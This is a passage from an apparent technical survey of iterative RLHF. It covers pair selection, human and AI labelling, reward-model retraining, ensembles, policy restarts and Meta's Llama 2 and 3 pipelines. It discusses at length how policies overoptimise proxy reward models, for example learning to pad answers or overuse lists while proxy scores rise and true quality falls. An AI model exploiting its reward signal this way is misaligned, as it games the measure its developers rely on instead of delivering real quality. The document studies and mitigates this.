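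| Pair shown to the judge | Responses judged per prompt | Reward model gain | DPO policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 2 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | 28.7 | 3.6 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 2 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
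| A large and a small Qwen model's responses | 0 | 10.0 | 13.7 |

The researchers treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for policies as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for the reward model, and worse for DPO. Pairing responses with a large predicted gap did well on both measures with only two judgements per prompt. The last rule, which assumes that the larger model's response is better, produced the best DPO policy but by far the worst reward model. A rule that works for DPO may therefore be a poor choice for retraining a reward model.

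Pairing two probable winners did worse than random pairing, which suggests that not every comparison should be between two strong responses. But these responses came from 30 models of very different quality, and the benchmark covers a broad range of comparisons. It does not test whether the reward model can rank one policy's best responses, so the result does not rule out comparing those.

Other work favours comparisons between closely matched responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection method on near-ties because their outcomes are the least predictable. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) got their best results when labels were limited by combining a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records, with an estimate of how informative each pairing would be.

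A small calculation helps to reconcile these findings. Suppose that a response's score is a weight times one feature, and that comparisons are used to estimate the weight. The information in one comparison is then proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²,

where p is the predicted probability of either outcome. The first part is largest for a tie, but two responses that tie because they have the same feature value reveal nothing about the weight. If the true weight is 1, the most informative gap is about 2.4, where the favourite wins 92% of the time. With many features, two responses can have equal scores and still differ greatly in content, and these are the near-ties worth labelling. Near-duplicates are a waste of labels.

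Active selection may help less when all the responses come from one policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it in online DPO, with policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters that trained on their own labelled responses. Their active method chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. It did not consistently beat random pairs on win rate, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long as with random selection. It did prevent some collapses in a fragile 2-billion-parameter model, which lost roughly 10 points of benchmark accuracy on average when trained on random pairs under two of the judges. Oh, Lee and colleagues tested only one active method and did not train reward models.

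A sensible mixture of new comparisons would pair many of the reward model's top-scoring responses with ordinary responses from the same policy, and some with other top-scoring responses that differ clearly in content. It would also include some random pairs to measure how well the reward model performs on the policy's normal output.

The mixture may also need some low-scoring responses. Pukdee and colleagues varied the mix of response quality in the pool. On safety prompts, adding more low-scoring responses raised accuracy the most, while adding more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. A later policy may produce few unsafe responses, so samples from older snapshots can keep the boundary between safe and unsafe responses in the data.

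### Human labels and AI labels

*RLHF Workflow*, by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), is an influential early recipe for training open models without new human labels. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained a reward model on public comparisons. Each of three iterations used 20,000 new prompts. The policy generated several responses to each prompt (the paper gives both 8 and 16), half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The responses with the highest and lowest reward model scores formed a pair, and DPO trained the policy on all pairs collected so far.

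On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate was 10.2% after SFT, 22.5% after ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, and 31.3% after the three iterations. The reward model never changed, so this gain came from applying what it had already learned to the policy's own responses. The policy also picked up the reward model's preference for long answers. Subtracting a small penalty per character from the reward made responses 42% shorter and raised the win rate to 38.1%, but lowered the score on another chat benchmark, which does not adjust for length, from 29.1 to 22.1.

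A team cannot refresh a reward model with labels that the model itself produced. If the team samples labels from the reward model's predicted probabilities, the updates cancel out on average. The new labels must come from a source with information that the reward model lacks.

Another AI model can judge the comparisons. AI judges are cheap and consistent, while crowdworkers are often inconsistent. In one sample of 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had been trained on crowdworkers' labels.

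In its first iteration, the Skywork project compared human and AI judgements. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on carefully checked data and added public comparisons filtered in different ways. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above what they achieved without them.

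The labellers' guidelines and tools mattered as much as the fact that they were human. In a second test, comparisons from labellers who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines for each comparison raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines, code execution and AI assistants, raised it to 3.2. Labellers still had to make the final judgement themselves. The AI judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better, especially with the same tools.

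If a team adds 50,000 AI labels to 2,000 human ones and weights them equally, the human labels make up about 4% of the data and can hardly correct a consistent bias in the AI judge. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead adjusts for the judge's bias, and it got better results than simply mixing the labels. Lambert notes that the ratio of human to AI comparisons used to train the latest models is not public.

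Users are another source of labels. They know what they wanted from a prompt and may understand a specialised topic better than a hired labeller, but nobody supervises them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from two different models and estimating the quality of each user's labels before training on them.

### How many comparisons, and how often

Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and puts the cost of a small one at around $500,000. Teams often discard much of the first batches while they refine the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They need to book specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead, so they may have to choose prompts before the policy that will answer them exists. Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 arrived in 14 batches.

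Weekly updates seem to result more from such delivery schedules than from experiments on the best interval. More frequent updates keep the comparisons closer to the current policy, but each one adds fewer new labels. Anthropic's 4,400 comparisons a week would have been a small dataset for training a reward model from scratch, but Anthropic added them to nearly 100,000 existing helpfulness comparisons.

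The team has to keep some of each batch for testing. With 1,000 held-out comparisons and an accuracy of about 67%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Testing the old and new reward models on the same comparisons usually makes a difference between them easier to detect. If a new batch brings no measurable gain, the team should check the labels and the choice of pairs before ordering more comparisons of the same kind.

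The team also has to keep the pipeline ready throughout the contract, because comparisons left unused for weeks come from a policy that has since changed. Lambert warns that inexperienced teams can reach the final weeks without a better model. Deliveries continue anyway, so the last batches compare responses from policies the team has little confidence in.

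## Retraining the reward model and choosing where the policy restarts

An invented example shows how new comparisons can correct a reward model. Suppose that the model gives each response a score of

quality + 0.6 × length,

where length counts hundreds of words beyond the first policy's usual answer. Response A has a quality of 1.0 and runs 200 words over, so it scores 1.0 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2. Response B has a quality of 1.5 and the usual length, so it scores 1.5. Best-of-n picks A, fine-tuning makes such responses more common, and the policy's answers grow longer. Labellers then compare these long answers with one another. They care much less about length than the reward model does, and retraining on their labels cuts the length weight from 0.6 to 0.1. A now scores 1.2, B still scores 1.5, and B wins.

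The old comparisons could not have revealed the error. Two answers by the first policy to the same prompt might differ by 20 words, or 0.2 on this scale. If they are equally good, the reward model predicts that the longer one wins 53% of the time with a length weight of 0.6, and 50.5% with a weight of 0.1. Labelling noise easily hides this difference. With 1,000 such comparisons, the standard error of the length weight is about 0.3, even if the reward model measures quality perfectly.

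The first weight predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, and the second predicts 43%. The information a comparison provides about the weight grows with the square of the difference in length, so a pair that differs by 200 words provides about a hundred times as much as a pair that differs by 20.

A refresh can fail for the same reason. If the new policy adds 300 words to every answer, its responses again differ little in length, so comparing them with one another barely changes the weight. Pairing some of them with responses from an older snapshot solves this.

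### Which comparisons to train on

After several rounds, a team has multiple batches of comparisons. It can retrain the reward model on the newest batch, on a sample from all batches, or on all the comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues tested these options by simulating the whole loop. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the labellers. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a reward model from the same starting checkpoint, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for one configuration with four.

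Pooling all the comparisons worked best. Pooling had the clearest advantage in gold reward when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from the SFT policy. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward of first-round policies fell below zero. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive with all three ways of choosing data.

Much of pooling's advantage probably came from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options each used 1,000. Between those two, a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest batch. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so extra data was especially valuable here.

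Training on old comparisons along with new ones need not dilute a correction. In the length example, 1,000 old pairs provide about a hundredth as much information about length as 1,000 new ones. Training on both gives a weight of roughly (0.6 + 100 × 0.1)/101, or 0.105, close to the 0.1 from the new pairs alone. For other features, such as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, the old batch may provide most of the information. Dilution is a problem when the old labels follow a different standard, for example because the team has since rewritten its guidelines, and the team should then relabel or drop those comparisons.

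*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also supports mixing data. Its method updates the reward model without new human labels, training it on early comparisons labelled by the original reward model and on comparisons between successive policies. The final policy was worse when the reward model trained on only one of these.

Pooling takes more computation each round. Over four rounds, the reward models train on a total of ten batches instead of four, and over 15 rounds they train on 120 instead of 15. Human labels usually cost far more than this extra training.

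Some teams also filter out comparisons that could teach a length bias. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), whose *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 generations of Meta's social chat models, filtered pairs by differences in length and emoji count to stop the reward model from relying on such superficial features. This helps when the labellers favour long answers. In the example above, however, the labellers judged length sensibly, and the pairs with large length differences supplied the correction. Removing all of those pairs would have left the length weight as uncertain as before.

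### Fresh or continued training

The new reward model can start from a pretrained or SFT model, or from the previous round's reward model. Wolf and colleagues always started afresh, and Nie and colleagues initialised their preference models from Llama 3.1 70B. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same choice for agents that follow people's instructions. The researchers combined the feedback from the first and second rounds, then started the reward model and the agent from the same pretrained agent.

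*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the opposite approach for a mathematics model. Its iterative version continues training the old reward model on samples from the current policy, with 10% historical data mixed in. The policy also continues from its latest version, which becomes the new reference policy for the KL penalty.

Continued training takes less compute because most of its data is new, but it may stop before it has corrected an error. In the length example, B scores higher than A only when the length weight falls below 0.25. If a short training run lowers the weight from 0.6 to 0.3, A still scores higher, 1.6 to 1.5.

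Continuing to train the same reward model on the full pooled dataset avoids forgetting but repeats the oldest labels most often. With one pass per round, the model has trained on the first batch four times by the fourth round and on the newest batch once. It may memorise mistakes in the early labels. A fresh start gives every comparison the same number of passes, which makes it the safer default if the team has enough compute.

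### Ensembles and averaged weights

A team can keep the reward model from every round and combine the models' scores instead of pooling comparisons. In the length example, the result depends on how the team combines the scores.

| Scoring method | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 2.2 | 1.5 | A |
| New reward model | 1.2 | 1.5 | B |
| One model trained on pooled comparisons | 1.2 | 1.5 | B |
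| Mean of the old and new scores | 1.7 | 1.5 | A |
| Lower of the old and new scores | 1.2 | 1.5 | B |

Averaging the two models' scores brings the error back because it gives the old and new length weights equal influence, even though the old weight is based on far weaker evidence. Averaging the models' weights has the same effect here because each score is a weighted sum.

In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the scores or weights of the 70-million-parameter reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as pooling the comparisons.

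Ensembles have done better when all the members train on the same comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. They compared the mean score, the lowest score, and a third rule:

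mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores.

The variance term penalises responses on which the models disagree. If two models give response A scores of 2.2 and 1.2, the variance is 0.25. With λ = 0.5, A's combined score falls from 1.7 to 1.575, which is still above B's 1.5. With λ = 1, it falls to 1.45, which is below B's score.

With best-of-n on up to 12,500 samples, all three rules raised the final gold reward over single reward models by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, but the two cautious rules did not. With PPO, they needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

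Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained several language models with different random seeds and turned each into several reward models. The reward models were nearly equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

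Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. On summarisation with best-of-n, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the SFT policy's 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model, and to 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Few teams can afford to pretrain several large models for this.

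Even the separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, versus about 8% of the responses in the comparison data. Summaries also doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble scored these features highly, so no way of combining their scores would have removed the error.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same limit mathematically. If the errors of the m models in an ensemble are independent and average zero, the loss in gold reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern on primary-school maths problems. Using several evaluator models gave a smoother reward than using one, but late in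 training accuracy still fell while the reward kept rising.

An ensemble of reward models therefore cannot replace new comparisons. Five reward models trained on the first round's data would all give length a weight near 0.6, because the error comes from the labels they share.

An ensemble also has to run every member on every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this computation by putting three scoring layers on one shared model. This design lessened overoptimisation compared with a single reward model under PPO. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the weights of several reward models trained on the same comparisons, in different orders and with slightly different settings, to produce one model. A policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according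 to an AI judge.

Averaging the weights works only because all the models start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close enough together that the average is also a good model. This usually isn't true of separately pretrained networks, so a team cannot use averaging to combine the more varied models in Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer network to show why averaging models' weights can also be more robust to labelling mistakes than averaging their scores. If a share p of the models learn to use a feature, averaging scores keeps the feature at strength p, while averaging weights keeps it at p². A quirk learned by one model in five keeps 20% of its strength when scores are averaged and 4% when weights are averaged. A bias that every model has learned keeps its full strength either way.

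*Alignment Tampering* (2026) confirms that weight averaging does not remove a bias already present in the comparison data. When PPO trained a policy against the averaged reward model, the share of biased responses rose, and it rose faster than with two other reward models designed to resist exploitation. Wolf and colleagues also got weak results with weight averaging, but probably for a different reason. They averaged models from different rounds that had trained on different data, which mixed newer corrections with older mistakes.

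### Where the policy restarts

With a new reward model, the team has to decide which policy to train next. It can return to the SFT policy, continue from the latest policy, or start from a blend of weights. The blend tested by Wolf and colleagues is

next start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × policy trained from it,

where η is between 0 and 1. Let Δ₁ be the change in weights made by the first round of training, Δ₂ the change made by the second, and so on. Repeating the formula gives

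start of round k = SFT weights + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ₋₁).

Setting η to 0 restarts every round from the SFT policy, and setting it to 1 continues from the latest policy. At η = 0.5, the starting point keeps half of every earlier change, including harmful ones, which remain until later training reverses them.

Restarting from SFT was the most robust choice in the experiments. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in the second round. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because long training had reduced the variety of their responses. Blending improved results steadily from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but the most severely overoptimised runs did not recover even with blending.

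These results come from runs with almost nothing to prevent overoptimisation. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02, and every run continued for the full 6,000 steps. A team that stops each round before quality declines would start the next round from a much better policy. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against continuing from an overoptimised policy than against continuing from the previous round's policy in general.

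Blending has also worked at a larger scale. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained several copies of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma policy separately, merged them, and blended the result with the previous starting point. Repeating this gave higher reward at the same KL divergence. But the reward model stayed fixed, so the experiment does not test whether blending helps a policy unlearn behavior that a newer reward model scores lower.

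A restart also changes which responses the reward model has to score. In the length example, a policy restarted from the SFT model writes answers of ordinary length again, then moves towards whatever the new reward model rewards. The reward model must score both the early and the late responses accurately, which is another reason to keep the old comparisons.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent's predicted reward rose while its actual game score collapsed. A reward model that guided one agent well can therefore fail with another that explores different behaviour. The risk is probably smaller for a language policy restarted from SFT, because the first batch of comparisons covers its starting behaviour. But a reward model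 that passes tests on the latest policy's responses may still fail to guide a restarted one.

Restarting from the SFT model loses less progress with rejection sampling than with PPO. PPO samples from the restarted policy, so it has to find good responses again. With rejection sampling, a team can sample from the latest policy and fine-tune the SFT model on the best responses, which carry over the earlier improvement. For Llama 2, Meta also reused good responses from earlier rounds.

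*Qwen-CUA* (2026) uses this approach for a computer-use agent. Every SFT run starts from the same earlier checkpoint, and each round updates the training data to target tasks the current agent still fails. The paper's stated aim is to avoid "inherited optimization drift". *ROSS* (2026) supports the idea that saved responses can preserve much of the progress. It fine-tuned two models, one from before the original post-training and one from after it, on the same records from past reinforcement learning, and they reached similar scores.

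The data can also carry over the latest policy's mistakes. If that policy has learned to pad its answers, its selected responses may all be padded, and fine-tuning on them teaches the SFT model to pad too. The team should score the samples with the retrained reward model, even if the old one has already scored them. The team can also add samples from older policies where the latest policy produced no good response.

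### Why the gains flattened, and how far the results carry

Wolf and colleagues found that most methods improved more slowly after about three rounds. But Gao and colleagues' formula for k rounds predicts a peak gold reward proportional to k, so a fourth round should add as much as the first.

That formula assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, so the experiment tests it imperfectly. When the policy restarts from SFT each round, the result depends on how much a single PPO run can improve it. As the proxy reward model gets closer to the gold model, less of that possible improvement remains, so the gains should flatten. Policies that continued from the latest version matched the formula's assumption better, but they performed worst.

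Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first. Comparing distributions may miss some errors, because it doesn't show which response received which score. Two reward models can produce the same distribution while ranking the responses in opposite orders.

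These results come from small-scale experiments, so they are limited evidence about large projects. Merging reward models became competitive when their size rose from 70 million to 160 million parameters. If slightly more than doubling the size can change the ranking of methods, the ranking at 70 billion parameters is uncertain. Pooling comparisons and restarting from SFT was the most robust combination at both sizes, though.

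The simulated labeller was also a single fixed model, which a proxy can gradually learn to imitate. Human labellers disagree, follow changing guidelines and leave the project, so a real pipeline may gain less from each round of labels, or keep improving for longer because later labels are better.

In these experiments, the ways of combining reward models gave similar results up to about 50 nats, whereas three rounds of best-of-16 reach at most about 7 nats. A team that does a few modest rounds of rejection sampling may therefore see much smaller differences between the methods than the experiments showed, although distances under PPO and best-of-n are not directly comparable.

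Nie and colleagues describe 15 generations, which shows that a large project can continue well beyond three rounds. Seven of the eight models deployed after launch increased user engagement over the baseline in week-long randomised tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how broadly people used the chat characters and 19.4% in how deeply they engaged with them. Greater engagement doesn't necessarily mean better answers, and because the team also introduced new user conversations, features and training goals, the gains don't show the effect of retraining the reward model alone.

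The benefit of pooling is the finding most likely to hold at a larger scale, because pooling adds evidence and requires no assumptions about how the policy trains. Three rounds should not be treated as a limit. A team can run a similar simulation before paying for labels. Each four-round run took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model.

### Comparing scores from successive reward models

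A retrained reward model can rank responses in the same order as the old one and still give them very different scores. Suppose a team scores the same 500 stored responses with both models. The old model's scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the new model's average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The latest policy's responses average 2 under the old model and 5 under the new one. The policy's average is 3 points higher under the new model, but it has dropped from 1.5 to 1.0 standard deviations above the stored responses' average.

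The level of the scores can change because comparisons do not determine it, and the shift can differ between prompts. The scale can change because score gaps reflect how consistently labellers choose one response over another. If clearer guidelines raise their agreement on a pair from 73% to 88%, the gap that best fits the labels doubles from 1 to 2. Changes in how the team pairs responses or how long it trains the model can have similar effects.

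The usual correction is to recentre and rescale the scores:

standardised score = (score − average) / standard deviation.

Wolf and colleagues show that if two reward models' scores differ only by an added constant and a positive factor, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation makes the scores identical. To compare rounds, the team has to calculate the average and standard deviation on the same stored responses for every model. If it used each policy's own responses instead, every policy would average zero, and the averages would not show any progress.

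Ensembles also need this adjustment. If the new reward model in the length example added 3 to every score, A would get 4.2 and B 4.5. The lower of the old and new scores would then always come from the old model, and A would win again by 2.2 to 1.5. If the ensemble averages the scores instead, an added constant does not affect the ranking, but the model with the larger scale has more influence.

Eisenstein and colleagues prevent arbitrary shifts in the scores by adding a small penalty to the reward model's loss. The penalty is proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, so it pulls their average towards zero. Scores of 4.2 and 4.5 would move towards −0.15 and 0.15, keeping the same gap. Over several rounds, however, the training pairs improve, so a score of zero comes to represent a better response. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference response to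 the same prompt avoids this and also removes any shift specific to that prompt.

The scale of the scores also affects policy training. If retraining doubles their spread and the team leaves β unchanged, the KL penalty has half as much weight relative to the reward, and the policy moves further from its reference. Rescaling the scores before training keeps the effect of β comparable between rounds.

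## Ordering the steps across rounds: Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta restarted the policy from the base model in every round of both Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). An improved policy could therefore help its successor only through the data it left behind, which consisted of its responses and people's comparisons of them. The two projects used this data in different orders, and their papers describe the steps in unusual detail. Documentation of later models can be much less detailed. For example, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found only a vague statement about filtering comparisons for Llama 4, which mentioned classifiers that select good prompts and responses.

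### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different model variants and chose the better one. The annotator also rated the difference on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and for safety they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers.

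The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, roughly three for each of the five RLHF versions. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they became faster with practice. Of the 1,418,091 comparisons, 55% came from the last four batches, so pooling them all still gave most of the weight to recent ones. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, every round contributed the same number, so by the fourth round the newest batch made up only a quarter of the pool.

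The later comparisons were also harder, because annotators moved from simple prompts to complex ones and near-ties became much more common as the models improved. On Meta's helpfulness data, the final helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 80.7% of the "significantly better" labels, but only 54.7% of the labels in the lowest category.

Touvron and colleagues used the ratings to change the reward model's loss. They required a larger score gap for clearer preferences by adding a margin m:

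loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred) + m)).

In one setting, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest category. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%, and the margin pushed scores towards two extremes, which can disturb PPO. Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as they collected more data.

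Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since detailed instructions for a crime may be helpful but are not safe. The safety model's training data included 10% helpfulness comparisons, which particularly improved its accuracy when both responses were safe. PPO needs a single reward, so the team combined the two scores with a rule:

- If the prompt had a tag marking it as risky, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
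- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The tags on risky prompts were therefore important, because an unsafe response to an untagged prompt could still receive a high reward for helpfulness if it scored above 0.15.

The table shows how the versions differed. Meta also retrained the reward models as new comparisons arrived.

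| Version | Responses used for fine-tuning | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chat model | 27,540 examples from annotators, after a start on public data | SFT |
| V1 | Best samples from the initial model | Rejection sampling |
| V2 | Best samples from V1 | Rejection sampling |
| V3 | Best samples from V2 | Rejection sampling |
| V4 | Best samples from V3 and all earlier rounds | Rejection sampling |
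| V5 | Best samples from V4 and all earlier rounds | Rejection sampling, then PPO |

Rejection sampling ran once per version. In a comment on an article by Raschka, a machine learning author, a reader who had corresponded with Meta's team said that the team first generated all the samples, then ranked them and fine-tuned the policy.

Touvron and colleagues describe rejection sampling and PPO as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many responses to each prompt from one fixed policy. PPO generates one response per prompt, but each batch comes from a policy already updated on the previous batch. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses, or about 100,000 to 200,000 responses. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a full run took between 18 and 37 hours.

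### What version 3 lost, and how Meta recovered it

Version 3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta noticed the decline by reading outputs. From then on, the team added top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds to the fine-tuning data. It reported considerable improvements but gave no figures.

Touvron and colleagues connect the problem to research on forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. But each version started from the base model, so version 3 had no weights from version 2 to overwrite. The loss probably came from the training data. If version 2 rarely produced good rhymes, or the reward model rarely selected them, version 3 had few to learn from.

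Suppose the latest reward model gives version 1's best poem for a prompt a score of 2.0 and version 2's best poem 1.2. Version 3 trains on the 1.2 poem if all candidates come from version 2, but on the 2.0 poem if version 1's samples stay in the pool. Adding old samples can never lower the top score for a prompt, as long as the same reward model scores all the samples.

Keeping old poems in the pool will reliably bring back the skill of rhyming only if the reward model scores poems with good rhymes higher than poems that don't rhyme. Pooling also strengthens selection by providing more candidates, since sixteen samples from each of three versions make 48.

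The larger amount of data may have helped Llama 2 as much as the inclusion of older samples. *EvolveSearch* (2025) describes a similar method for training a search agent and prioritizes the quantity of data over its quality. The method combines attempts from the current and previous iterations, then fine-tunes the base model on those with the most tool calls. Separating the two explanations for Llama 2 would require comparing version 4 with a model trained on an equally large set of samples from version 3 alone.

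Restarting from the base model addresses a different problem, the build-up of unwanted changes in the weights. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran repeated cycles of DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had a trait such as misanthropy. The trait grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial one. But restarting cannot restore a skill that is missing from the training data, so Llama 2 also needed the old samples.

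### Llama 3: rejection sampling, then DPO

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds that each followed the same steps. The paper covers models with up to 405 billion parameters.

| Step | Starting model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Collect comparisons | Several models from the previous round | Two responses per prompt, each from a different model |
| Train the reward model | Pretrained model | All comparisons so far |
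| Rejection sampling | Usually the best model from the previous round | 10 to 30 samples for each annotation prompt |
| SFT | Pretrained model | Selected samples, other synthetic data and some human-written examples |
| DPO | The new SFT model | Mainly the newest comparisons |

At the reward model, SFT and DPO steps, the team averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings.

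Annotators again rated the strength of each preference, but this time Meta discarded every comparison rated below "better". This removes the noisiest labels, but it also removes many comparisons between responses of similar quality, which the reward model has to judge when choosing among the best of 30 samples.

A new editing step may have made up for some of this loss. For some prompts, annotators improved the response they had chosen, which ranked the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. When an edited response differs from the original in only a few places, the label indicates fairly precisely what made it better.

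The paper gives the subjects of the comparisons but not their number. About 82% were general English, and 13% were coding, reasoning or tool use. Those technical subjects made up 36% of the SFT data, since Meta could generate and filter many of the examples without asking people to compare them. Rejection sampling on the annotators' prompts was thus one of several sources of SFT data.

The team also filtered the selected responses. A response counted as high quality if its reward model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the maximum rating. The two measures often disagreed, and the team found the most good examples by accepting responses that met either one. For code, the team required perfect ratings for both correctness and style. This initially lowered benchmark results because the filter mostly removed difficult prompts. The team then revised the answers to the hardest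 prompts until the answers passed.

For non-English prompts, Meta at first sampled Llama 3's responses at random temperatures between 0.2 and 1, but fixed the temperature at 0.6 in the final round because high temperatures led to unnatural switching between languages. Llama 2's best temperatures were about twice that final value. In later rounds, Meta also added instructions about tone and format when sampling responses.

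### Why DPO needs newer comparisons than the reward model

Suppose a first-round annotator preferred response A, of quality 2, to response B, of quality 1, and the current policy usually writes answers of quality 5. The label is still correct, so a reward model can learn from it what makes an answer better, and may need it to score weak samples properly.

DPO uses the same label to change the policy directly. For one comparison, it moves the policy's weights in the direction

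β × (1 − p) × (gradient of log π(preferred) − gradient of log π(rejected)),

where p is the probability that the policy's implied reward assigns to the label. When DPO starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so p is 50% for every comparison. A comparison from the first round therefore has the same weighting factor as one from last week, even if the current policy would almost never write either response.

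Running DPO on the old comparison makes A more probable relative to B. At best this has little effect on the policy's usual answers, and at worst it pulls them towards A, which is worse than they are. Meta's version of DPO increased this risk because it added the SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2. This term trains the policy to reproduce A.

The newest comparisons have better preferred responses, and their rejected responses are closer to the mistakes the current policy makes. They are not fully on-policy, because the previous round's models generated the responses and DPO trains a new SFT model. But that SFT model has learned largely from the previous round's samples, so its responses should be similar.

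A reward model can also learn from comparisons between responses from entirely different models. Touvron and colleagues kept public comparisons in their training data after finding that they did no harm.

### Distillation from the largest model

For Llama 2, only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for rejection sampling, and the models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters trained on the responses selected from those samples. Dong and colleagues had seen a clear benefit from sharing samples between models in this way in their small RAFT experiment. Meta left the analysis of its effect on Llama 2 to future work, so it is unclear how the smaller models would have done with their own samples. During PPO, the smaller models did learn from their own responses.

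Llama 3 provides some evidence that models benefit more from a larger model's data than from their own. Training on code data from a larger model significantly improved the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from, and in early experiments, training it on its own generated code did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs to check them, which added information the model did not have.

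A smaller model may be able to learn only part of what a larger model's outputs contain. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict the products of chemical reactions. They trained both on the same 40,000 explanations, written by a stronger model that was given the correct products. Accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 26.3% to 79.0% for a newer one with 27 billion.

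### Why rejection sampling comes first

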